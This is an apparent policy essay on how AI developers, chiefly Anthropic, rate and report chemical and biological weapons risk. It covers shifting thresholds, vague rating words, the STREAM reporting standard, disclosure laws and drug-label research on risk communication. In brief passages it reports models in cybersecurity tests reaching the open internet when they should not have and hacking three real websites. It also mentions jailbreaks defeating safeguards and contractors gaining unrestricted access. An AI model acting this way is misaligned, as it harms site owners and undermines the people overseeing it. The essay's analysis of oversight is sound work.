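This version is more precise, but it also requires less damage from the weapon and much more help from the model. Damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is now enough, whereas the February version required far worse. A model that saved the team years of work but left it still needing the specialist could have crossed the February threshold, but it would not cross the current one.

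Anthropic (2026) says on its policy updates page that it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". thezvi agrees that replacing a scarce expert is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about ignoring other routes and accuses Anthropic of moving the goalposts when it assessed Mythos 5. Whatever the motive, CB-2 findings from before and after May 26 rest on different definitions, and readers can use capability levels to compare models over time only if the definitions stay the same.

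### The February argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new policy. It described the threat from existing weapons as individuals or small groups with limited resources using a model to obtain one. In tests, Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, showed extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed noticeably less.

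Opus 4.6 had the ASL-3 protections, while Sonnet 4 had only lighter ones, such as training to refuse harmful requests.

Anthropic paid particular attention to universal jailbreaks when it judged the risk from Opus 4.6. These defeat a model's protections across a wide range of requests. It worried most about highly effective ones that were publicly known. A published jailbreak could give an unguarded model to large numbers of people instead of a single attacker. Anthropic rated the overall risk from existing weapons "very low but not negligible".

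For new weapons, the company worried about better-resourced attackers, including teams with expert support. It judged that Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough to help such teams, or to enable a novice to develop such weapons. Its only current safeguard against this threat was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities, though it might add filters later. It rated the risk "low", with "substantial uncertainty".

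Anthropic thus gave the lower rating to the threat for which its model was more capable. Opus 4.6 had enough knowledge of existing weapons to need strong protections, which lowered the rating for that threat. It seemed unable to help much with new weapons, but Anthropic was less sure of this, had fewer defenses in place and feared far greater damage. A reader who saw only capability levels would probably have ranked the two threats the other way round, which makes this the February report's best example of what a judgement of the remaining risk adds.

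The example also depends on whether the safeguards worked as Anthropic believed. But the filters were not running on some of its contractors' traffic, and the company later corrected its February rating for existing weapons to "low".

### The August argument

In the August report, which runs to 186 pages, Anthropic put numbers on part of the biological threat. thezvi describes how the company split a catastrophe with a new weapon into three steps:

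- Each hostile group or state has a 1% to 10% chance of making a well-resourced attempt.
- Each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19.
- If an attempt succeeds, there is a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone uses the weapon or releases it by accident.

Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 per decade for a single group, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. The totals thezvi reports are ten times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which would fit an assumption of about ten such groups. The highest total is about 0.2% a year.

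At 0.2%, the top of Anthropic's range, the catastrophe is unlikely but the expected harm is enormous. Anthropic calculated that a 1% yearly chance of another event as damaging as COVID-19 would mean expected losses of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and it believes a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage. A 0.2% chance of ten times the damage gives twice the expected loss of a 1% chance of another COVID-19. If a company describes such a threat as "low", it needs to specify whether it means the probability or the expected harm, because readers could easily find 0.2% reassuring.

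The blogger thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance that someone would use a finished weapon or let it escape. thezvi also asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much help the AI gives. This is a serious objection, because the AI's contribution is the main thing a risk report has to judge. The three ranges describe the overall risk of catastrophe, so a reader who wants to know how much of it comes from Claude still has to rely on Anthropic's verbal rating.

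The evidence on that point was mixed. Anthropic considered its models' performance on realistic biological tasks, comparisons with experts, experts' opinions of the models and the results of uplift trials. It argued that an attacker was unlikely to gain much from a single conversation because the models had poor strategic judgement. But as thezvi points out, an attacker might be stuck on a single problem, and one good answer could then matter a great deal.

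Anthropic also reported weaknesses in its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute seemed better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. A few contractors had obtained unrestricted access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, though Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk low. The company's greatest worry about the gap in its filters was that it might have made similar mistakes it had not yet found. It summed up the biological risk as low but not negligible.

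### What the rating words mean

Anthropic rated four threats in each report:

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |
| Sabotage or other misaligned behavior by a model | Very low but not negligible | Low |
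| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |

None of these words corresponds to a published number or range. thezvi, who worked through the whole August report, does not think a strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used similar language before the new policy, finding a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions. Readers of the February table can't tell whether the plain "very low" for automated research means that this risk was negligible.

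Even attentive readers can miss such small differences. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", although it was "very low" in February. Anthropic has also confused the two ratings. In June, it corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card, which gave the alignment risk as "low" where the detailed section had "very low". Seven weeks later, it raised its rating for misaligned behavior to "low" in the August report.

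By August, all four threats had some form of the same rating. OpenAI has a similar problem with its High level, which no longer separates most of its new models from one another. A report that explains its reasoning gives readers other ways to tell the threats apart, but most people will see only the ratings. For example, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the risks were still low but not as low as before.

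The ratings also have little direct effect on what Anthropic must do. If the industry-wide risk from systems like Anthropic's is judged "high", and the company defends going ahead partly by comparing itself with its rivals, the policy requires it to publish an analysis of those rivals and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. A change from "very low" to "low" adds no similar duties.

### A rating raised for uncertainty

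Anthropic raised its August rating for misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", but not because it had found a more dangerous model. It wrote that it had chosen the higher rating out of caution and that its arguments would "likely still support" the old one. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. According to thezvi, models in one set of tests had open internet access 141,006 times when they should not have had it, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

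These incidents are new evidence, mainly about how well Anthropic notices its own mistakes, but they can still raise the estimated risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is 95% sure its safeguards work. If they work, the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 100,000, and if they don't, it is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 6 in 100,000. If the developer discovers an embarrassing mistake and becomes only 80% sure, the safeguards probably still work, but the overall chance more than triples, to about 21 in 100,000.

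How readers should respond to a higher risk rating depends on the reason for it. If the model has become more capable, a regulator might ask for stronger safeguards. If the developer has become less sure that its safeguards work, an audit would be more useful, because the auditor may find nothing wrong or may find another gap. A company that uses the model could check whether it relies on the safeguard in question and add one of its own.

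Anthropic could publish its best estimate of the risk and its confidence in that estimate separately, because a single word cannot convey both. For example, it could write "very low, but our confidence has fallen from high to moderate" and list the findings that would restore its confidence. It came close to this in February, when it rated the risk from new weapons "low" and added that the uncertainty was substantial.

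However, caution may not fully explain the August change. Anthropic had also considered the risk that someone would deliberately train a model to misbehave, and rated it "low". The overall risk can't be lower than one of its parts, so thezvi argues that the overall rating had to be at least "low" anyway. Critics can find this kind of inconsistency only when a developer publishes its argument.

### What outside reviewers found

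In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section of the February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. Even after seeing some material that Anthropic had not made public, METR found that the report did not "adequately" support Anthropic's conclusion. It identified significant problems with the overall argument and with how Anthropic had interpreted its results on model use.

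The finding concerns the quality of Anthropic's argument, and the risk could have been very low even if the argument was poor. But the criticism is serious, because only reasoning distinguishes a reasoned judgement from a bare opinion. By August, Anthropic was less confident about this threat, in part because models were scoring too well on its best tests for the results to be informative.

METR's review gives good reason to publish a developer's risk argument and have someone else check it. The review shows that developers can't be trusted to grade themselves, and it was possible only because Anthropic had written its argument down and shared some of the unpublished evidence.

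The biological sections need such a check at least as much, because much of their evidence is expert opinion. Only three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, so replacing one of them could noticeably change the result. An outside reviewer could ask how Anthropic chose them and whether others would agree. Anthropic could make such reviews routine by adding CB-1 and CB-2 to the conditions that trigger them.

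## The case for a standard record of test results, with a fuller version for regulators

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. The older o1 had the same score, so readers could reasonably conclude that o3 was no better at this kind of work. OpenAI had used an easier form of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that helped create the test, later recommended a form in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

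Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) use this case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to show how much a score depends on method. OpenAI had stated which form of the test it used, but not that this choice could hide a difference between the two models. A capability level or a rating such as "low" gives readers even less information.

Supporters of a standard record think that a developer's judgment of its own model should not be final. If every developer reports the same facts about each test under the same headings, a virologist or government scientist can accept the results and still reject the developer's conclusion. Fixed headings also expose gaps, as they do on drug labels. A developer that never compared its model with human experts would have to say so and explain why, whereas few readers would notice the omission in a free-form system card.

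The extra work should be modest, because a developer that has run a test properly already knows how many questions it contained and who marked the answers. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for STREAM, their proposed standard, and found that many took only a few sentences.

### What STREAM asks for

STREAM has 28 criteria. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, on chemical and biological topics.

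Three criteria link each test to a danger. First, the developer describes the kind of attacker and weapon it is concerned about and explains why the test fairly measures the relevant skill. Second, it states which scores would show that the model has or lacks that skill, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In one invented example, the threshold is 60%, the average for science undergraduates. A lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, but a higher one only means that more testing is needed. Third, the developer includes a sample question and answer and says whether they are typical.

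Nine criteria deal with how the developer built and marked the test. The developer gives the number of questions and, if it used only part of a longer test, explains how it selected them. It describes the form of the answers and any change from the designers' recommended method. OpenAI's report on o3 fell short on this point. The developer also says who wrote and checked the answer key. If people marked the answers, it gives their qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. If another AI model marked them, the developer names the model, describes its instructions and says whether anyone compared its marks with a human's.

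A low score can mean that the model is weak, that it refused to answer or that the testers didn't try hard. STREAM therefore has three criteria on test conditions. The developer states which version it tested and how that differs from the public one. It lists the safeguards that were on and any attempts to get around them. It describes how the testers got the best performance out of the model, including their prompts, the tools they supplied and the limits on computing time.

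The developer reports the average score and often the highest, because one dangerous answer may matter more than many harmless ones. It also reports a margin of error, the number of runs and any results under different conditions, which can differ considerably. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% in the standard setup but 63.7% when it has extra software and more time and the testers keep the best of five attempts.

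Five criteria cover comparisons. If people took the same test, the developer describes who they were, how they scored and what time and tools they had. If not, it explains why not and offers another comparison, such as with a more capable model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with one another can hide rising danger, because each new model looks normal beside the last.

The remaining five criteria concern the developer's conclusion. The developer states how capable and risky it believes the model to be, and which evidence counted most. It describes the results that would have changed its mind, and says whether it registered them in advance with an outside party. It predicts how much better users will get at drawing out the model's abilities over the next three to six months. It also reports how long its safety staff had to study the results before release, and any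 notable disagreement among them. In the sample entry on disagreement, three of the eight members of an imaginary safety team dispute the official rating, and the developer explains what each of them thought.

A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting nearly all of it. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report not detailed enough for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any applicable criterion. Information in a separate paper doesn't count, because readers should be able to find the evidence in one place.

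STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer can run a poor test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. The standard also wasn't designed for attacks by human testers or for uplift trials, which need their own reporting rules. Because benchmarks measure only capability, readers would learn very little from even a perfect STREAM record about how well the filters on the public product work.

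### What three developers left out

Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed then available. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They sent their scores to the companies for comment.

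They treated alternatives, such as human and automated marking, as one item, which left 23 criteria. At least one report met 16 of these at least partly for some test, and eight fully. No single test came close to that combined total:

| Model | Test or tests | Criteria at least partly met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | Fixing laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 that applied |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 that applied |
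| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 that applied |

The developers could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. On the virology test, Google DeepMind was the only one of the three companies to give margins of error and the only one to omit human scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to Google DeepMind's chart, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. But Google DeepMind's own chart compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it had reached expert level.

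No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these omissions: sample questions, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. For Opus 4, Anthropic reported a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't print any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had recalled facts or planned a procedure.

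These scores warrant some caution because all three analysts had helped write STREAM, they applied it to reports that came out before the standard existed, and their sample was small. Nobody seems to have published STREAM scores for later models, although Reed and colleagues recommended doing so. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) provided a broader comparison of the tests reported by eight developers. It credited Anthropic with running its final safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but noted that the company had not tested for chemical risk.

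More detailed reporting is possible. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a small programming model that anyone can download, includes the exact prompts, the settings for each model, margins of error for the biology tests and a table of refusals. Meta concluded that the model adds no serious risk because comparable free models do as well or better. But the report also shows that human experts scored 22.0% on the virology test, while Meta's model scored 23.8% and the strongest rival 40.7%. A reader who thinks that free models are already too capable could accept every figure and still reject Meta's reasoning, because the comparison shows only that the model is no more capable than the others.

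Meta also disclosed that it had not retrained the model to remove its safety training, on the assumption that an attacker would not be an expert in language models. That assumption is questionable for a model that anyone can modify.

### Ideas from drug regulation

Some researchers want AI products to carry labels like those on prescription drugs. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, a professor at MIT, describes a "responsible use" label for AI in health care that she and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University proposed. The label would list the model's "ingredients", meaning the data behind it, along with completed studies, possible side effects, and approved and unapproved uses. If a developer had tested a model for turning doctors' notes into billing codes, Ghassemi says, the label could disclose that it tends to overbill for certain conditions. Users would also know not to rely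 on it to decide which patients see a specialist. Developers and the organizations using their models would write the first version, and someone else, possibly a federal health agency, would check the claims before use.

A simple version already exists. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* describes a label that the institute first published in 2020 for one hospital model, Sepsis Watch, and later updated to comply with a federal rule on health software.

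These labels are meant for people who want to use a product properly. A hospital has good reasons to follow a label that says "not approved for referrals", but listing weapons under "unapproved uses" would not stop someone who intends to misuse a model. A label could still help a vaccine company that needs to know which legitimate tasks a model will refuse. Ghassemi also expects developers who know they must disclose a weakness to take more care to avoid it, and this could apply to misuse as well.

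AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) focuses more on what happens before a label exists. The institute, a US research organization, brought together specialists in drugs and AI to discuss whether AI needs its own FDA. It took no position on creating a new agency but praised how FDA had made companies produce knowledge. A company that wants to sell a drug has to investigate how well the drug works and how it causes harm, and give FDA large amounts of internal documentation. FDA does its own analysis of this material, sometimes disagrees with the company, and makes much of the information public.

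The AI Now Institute thinks this approach suits finished applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose model might cause harm. This objection is weaker for biological and chemical weapons, since developers have already identified these risks and test for them. A more serious difficulty is that STREAM is voluntary, so a developer can leave half the form blank and still release its model, whereas the FDA can keep a drug off the market if the company's evidence is inadequate.

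### When detail does harm

The main objection to a full record is that attackers can read it too. A sample question might point them to a useful technique, and a description of how testers got around the safeguards might serve as instructions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets containing safety-critical information, findings from adversarial tests that could help malicious people, and test questions that could leak into a future model's training data and spoil the test.

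STREAM allows for this. A developer can black out part of a sample question and still show how hard it is. One invented example is about modifying a pathogen, with the organism, genes and laboratory steps removed. Readers can still see that the question requires a detailed plan in several parts and is about average in difficulty for the test. If a developer has to leave out something that a criterion requires, it can share the missing details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute. The developer loses no marks if it states in its report that it has done this and the independent body adds a statement about what it saw.

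Most of the record isn't sensitive. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many questions a test had or how many days the safety team had to study the results. Reed and colleagues highlight three omissions. The need for secrecy could explain the missing sample questions and test methods, but it is a poor reason for not saying what result would have changed the conclusion. Developers could more plausibly say that they weigh the evidence as a whole and can't reduce their judgement to a formula. Reed and colleagues suggest that they could still publish an indicative set of warning signs without binding themselves to it.

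Detail can also mislead people who mean no harm. A journalist could truthfully write that Meta's small model matches human virologists, and many readers would conclude that it can do a virologist's job. The test consists of written questions so hard that experts average 22%, and a good score doesn't demonstrate laboratory skill. Omitting the score would prevent this misunderstanding, but it would also keep specialists from noticing a real danger. A better solution is to open the record with a short summary, like the Highlights section of an FDA drug label, and to state next to each score what it can't establish.

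Some information is dangerous only for a while. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes a system based on how security researchers report software flaws. Anyone who discovers a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator in the US government, who would pass important reports to the agencies and companies able to respond. The public would hear after these defenders had time to prepare. This delay works well for cyberattacks, because a company can fix the flaw before anyone publishes it, but less well for biology, where a method for making a pathogen more dangerous may remain usable for decades.

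### What the law makes developers publish

Three sets of rules now combine publication with some form of secrecy. The first is the EU's AI Act, which places duties on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. These companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice. The second is California's SB 53. The third is New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. A 2026 amending bill, published by the New York State Senate as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original wording, so older descriptions of the law are out of date. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

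| Rules | What the public gets | What developers may withhold or file privately | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Summaries of the company's safety framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full documents go to the EU's AI Office. The summaries may omit details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | August 2025 |
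| California's SB 53 (as signed in 2025) | A safety framework from large developers, and a report with each new model | Redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal reasons. Summaries of the risks from internal use go to the state's emergency services office | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | A safety framework from large developers, and a report with each new model | Redactions for reasons that include trade secrets and cybersecurity | January 2027 |

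The EU code comes closest to the position that regulators should receive a fuller version. The model report for the AI Office must include all the relevant test results and explain how the company ran and scored the tests, how it drew out the model's abilities and how people performed in comparison. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This covers much of what STREAM recommends, but this detail goes to officials, and the code requires only high-level descriptions for the public.

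The American laws require less detail. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary, lists what every developer covered by the New York law must publish with a new model: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date and the intended uses. The list includes no test results, and a system card that contains the listed items is enough. California also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. A summary can meet that rule without giving the number of questions, the margin of error or the human score.

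California handles redactions well. A developer that redacts something must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. Investigators could later check whether the reason was genuine.

Both states also expect large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. New York will require them to "implement, publish, and adhere to" these documents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The value of this duty depends on what the frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many companies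 wrote that they "may consider" a step or would act "as appropriate". California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Some companies have revised their frameworks since they were scored.

Official standards for the tests themselves are still at an early stage. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft practices for benchmark tests of language models. The draft is mainly for people who run such tests, but NIST expects it to also help people who read the results.

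### What the regulator sees and the public does not

A drug label summarizes a much larger file. To get a drug approved, a company gives FDA full reports of its studies and data on individual patients, far more than any doctor could read. Doctors rely on the label partly because they know that FDA's scientists have examined the full file.

As AI Now Institute explains, a 2007 law requires FDA to share the analysis behind its decisions to approve new drugs, and requires companies to share some of their own data. A researcher who doubts a drug's label can look up FDA's reasoning and part of the evidence. Neither the EU code nor the two state laws gives the public a comparable official review of each AI model. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how carefully the AI Office had studied a developer's full report.

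One of STREAM's sample entries illustrates the problem. An imaginary developer promises to raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. Four concern its benchmark scores, an uplift trial, attempts to bypass the safeguards and the opinion of an expert panel. The fifth concerns internal tests of attack scenarios, whose details it keeps secret. If only two of the first four conditions hold, the rating depends on the secret tests, which are the only part of the report that readers can't check.

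The most obvious loss from keeping test results confidential is that outsiders can't catch mistakes. METR's review of Anthropic's February report showed that confidentiality doesn't make evidence stronger. A safety institute with a few biologists could miss an error that one of several hundred outside specialists would have spotted. Other developers also can't learn from a test they never see.

Readers also can't tell whether a company is withholding a result because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. This exposed many patients to serious heart risks. Merck was regulated throughout that time, so a confidential file doesn't guarantee that the important facts will come out.

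Some secrecy is still justified, because the public gains little from reading a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous. But the public can reasonably ask whoever has read the full version to say more than "We have reviewed the withheld material," which is too vague to be useful. The reviewer could state what it saw, what it could not test, and whether the withheld evidence makes the developer's published conclusion more or less convincing.

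SecureBio came close to this in a public summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI models. It reported that the models regularly steered risky biology questions towards safer answers. It also said it had not systematically tested whether a jailbreak could defeat these protections, so it was unsure whether they would hold against a highly motivated user. A regulator could publish a statement like that without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

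## Whether readers understand "low", "rare" and percentages

A developer that publishes a level, a rating or a table of scores relies on readers to understand its words and numbers as intended. European medicine leaflets are well suited to testing whether readers do, because each frequency word has an official range that researchers can compare with readers' estimates.

Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten randomized trials. In each trial, people read a short leaflet about a drug and then estimated the chance of a side effect as a percentage. The leaflets differed only in whether they gave the frequency as a word or a number. People who read a word gave much higher estimates than people who read a number:

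| Word | Official meaning | How much the word raised the average estimate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very common | 10% or more | 31.5 percentage points (19.8 to 43.3) |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 35.4 points (30.8 to 39.9) |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 11.2 points (5.7 to 16.7) |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10.1 points (4.6 to 15.6) |

The word "common" therefore raised estimates by more than three times the largest risk it is supposed to describe.

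Yang and colleagues report that in a study of 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol, those who read that a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34.2% on average, while those who saw the equivalent number put it at 8.1%. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% with the word and 2.1% with the number. Since "rare" means 0.1% at most, the average estimate was at least 180 times the true figure with the word and at least 20 times with the number.

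These averages exaggerate the typical reader's mistake. A reader can underestimate a 0.1% risk by at most 0.1 percentage points but can overestimate it by almost 100, so a few wild guesses raise the average a lot. Büchter and colleagues found that answers varied widely. But people who saw numbers could make wild guesses too, so this doesn't explain why people who saw words did worse.

Two British research groups ran all ten trials, and nearly all the participants were imagining an illness. But the effect also appeared in *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events*, a randomized survey of 939 US adults about COVID-19 vaccines. Frequency words raised the perceived risk of fever by 27 points and of headache, fatigue and heart inflammation by about 5 points each. Answers also varied more among people who read words. Yang and colleagues rate the overall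 evidence that frequency words inflate perceived risk as moderately certain.

### Does the mistake affect decisions?

In the trials that Büchter and colleagues pooled, people who read the risks of side effects as numbers were more willing to take the drug than people who read them as words. On a six-point scale, the difference was 1.45 points for very common side effects, 0.90 for common ones and 0.39 for rare ones. The words seem to have alarmed people unnecessarily and put them off the medicine.

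But *Risk communication in clinical trials* (Cheung, Wee and colleagues, 2010) found no such effect among 240 cancer and arthritis patients in Singapore. About a third said they would join a hypothetical painkiller trial, whether they had read the risks as frequencies (35.4%), percentages (32.5%) or words (35.9%). Patients may consider much besides side effects when deciding whether to join a trial, so they could misjudge a risk and still make the same choice.

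Cheung and colleagues also gave the patients numbers and asked them to choose the words. European regulators call a risk of 1 in 200 "uncommon", but only 29% of the patients chose that word, while 45% chose "common". For 1 in 4,000, only 24% chose the official word, "rare", and 34% chose "uncommon". The British readers who saw "common" took it to mean about a one-in-three chance, yet many of these patients used it for a risk of 1 in 200. The two groups differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that people translate words into numbers differently from how they translate numbers into words. So a developer can't find out how the public will read "low" by asking its own staff which word best fits their estimate.

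Choosing different words may not help much. Büchter and colleagues mention a study in general practice where patients gave their lowest frequency estimates for "almost never" and "rarely", but those estimates were still 9.9% and 7.5%. There may be no everyday word that conveys a risk of 1 in 1,000.

### Putting a number next to the word

European guidance now asks companies to give the frequency of a side effect as both a word and a number, as in "common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people)". In a trial with 339 people described by Yang and colleagues, this combination still led to higher estimates of risk than the number alone for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel that the researchers asked about. Four of the differences were statistically significant.

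Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence ...*, surveyed 1,003 adults in England about an imaginary new drug. Half of them read that it could cause dizziness and half that it could cause kidney failure, with both the word and the number. They then rated how likely they were to experience it themselves:

| Description | Rated it "likely" or "very likely" |
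| --- | --- |
| Very common (more than 1 in 10) | 51.9% |
| Common (up to 1 in 10) | 45.0% |
| Uncommon (up to 1 in 100) | 8.1% |
| Rare (up to 1 in 1,000) | 5.8% |
| Very rare (up to 1 in 10,000) | 4.1% |

The second row proves that some readers misunderstood. The side effect affects at most 1 person in 10, so nobody who trusted that number should have expected it, but almost half did. The first row doesn't prove this, because "more than 1 in 10" could mean 9 in 10.

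Participants gave similar answers whether the harm was dizziness or kidney failure. Education mattered more when the side effect was less frequent. People with no academic qualifications had nearly five times the odds of graduates of giving a higher likelihood rating to a "very rare" side effect, although only 44 participants had no qualifications. A summary that works for a developer's own staff, most of whom have degrees, could therefore alarm other readers.

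Many people also misunderstand a risk given only as a number. In the trials pooled by Büchter and colleagues that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% of people who had read the number could give the correct probability afterwards. Some may have been poor with figures, but others may have assumed their own risk was above average.

Readers can also repeat a number correctly without understanding what it means. In *A new graphical format to communicate treatment effects to patients*, about 85% of participants could identify the 9% of patients who would benefit from a treatment, but fewer than half fully understood the figure. Numbers can cause complacency as well as alarm. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of how doctors explain the risk of broken bones, reports that patients often see a score of 20% or more as low or intermediate, although specialists class it as high. Readers may therefore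 need help judging whether a stated probability is high.

### Which numbers work best

Risk specialists often recommend natural frequencies, which are counts of people ("9 out of 100 people" instead of "9%"). In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) gave 2,978 volunteers the same facts in one of six formats. Of those who saw natural frequencies, 86% said they understood the information well, a higher share than for any other format.

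Tests of actual understanding give less clear results. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) reports a trial of 2,944 US adults in which participants understood percentages alone as well as percentages combined with frequencies, and sometimes better. According to NEJM Clinician, each participant saw one of five formats and answered 18 questions, getting 13 or 14 right on average. A smaller trial, *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, found no significant difference between percentages and frequencies.

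In *What are natural frequencies?* (2011), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer blames the conflicting results on different definitions of the term. Natural frequencies help most when a reader has to combine several probabilities. For example, doctors often misjudge how likely a patient with a positive test is to have the disease, but do far better when they get the same facts as counts.

Filters on AI models raise the same problem. A hypothetical filter might catch 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, ten of them with attackers, it would flag nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations would be dangerous. Most readers who saw only the percentages would assume that a flagged user is probably dangerous. A company deciding whether to suspend flagged employees therefore needs the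 counts.

Readers need to know what a risk figure refers to, whatever its format. "A 2% risk" could mean 2% of users, 2% of attempts or a 2% chance over ten years. Even specialists leave out some of this information. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 documents designed to help patients choose a treatment. Of these, 143 described the group of people the numbers applied to, but only 68 gave the time period.

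The denominator should also stay the same throughout a document. European leaflets switch between 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and readers understand "1 in" figures poorly, according to *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020). Readers can compare 5 in 1,000 with 20 in 1,000 more easily than 1 in 200 with 1 in 50.

### Comparison with no treatment

In 1995, British media and letters to doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. The warning was accurate, but Büchter and colleagues point out that the absolute increase was only 0.014%.

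Carling and colleagues measured the effect of such wording by asking volunteers to imagine having high cholesterol and a 6% chance of heart disease over the next ten years. Statins would reduce this by 30%, to about 4.2%. When volunteers saw only the 30% reduction, 74% decided to take the pills. When they saw the same benefit in any of five absolute formats, between 51% and 56% did. Volunteers who saw the relative figure were more likely to choose the pills regardless of how much they worried about heart disease, cost or taking pills daily.

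Reports of uplift often use relative figures, such as the 4.7 times higher odds that CSIS cites for non-experts writing a virus protocol with AI. If 1% of non-experts could write one without AI, about 4.5% could with it. If half could already do so without AI, about 82% could with it. A regulator would react differently to these two results.

Hong and colleagues reported results for both groups in their laboratory trial, in which 68.8% of novices with AI grew cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. These figures show readers that the task was fairly easy even without AI, and that AI may have helped an extra 13 or 14 people in every 100.

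### The drug facts box

The doctors Schwartz and Woloshin combined several of these ideas in a one-page table called the drug facts box. For each good or bad outcome, the box lists the percentage of people who experience it with and without the drug. Their box for Abilify as an additional treatment for depression shows that an extra 11% of patients improved substantially, while an extra 21% developed severe restlessness. In its advertising, the company had listed this restlessness with headaches and nausea and given no figures for the benefit.

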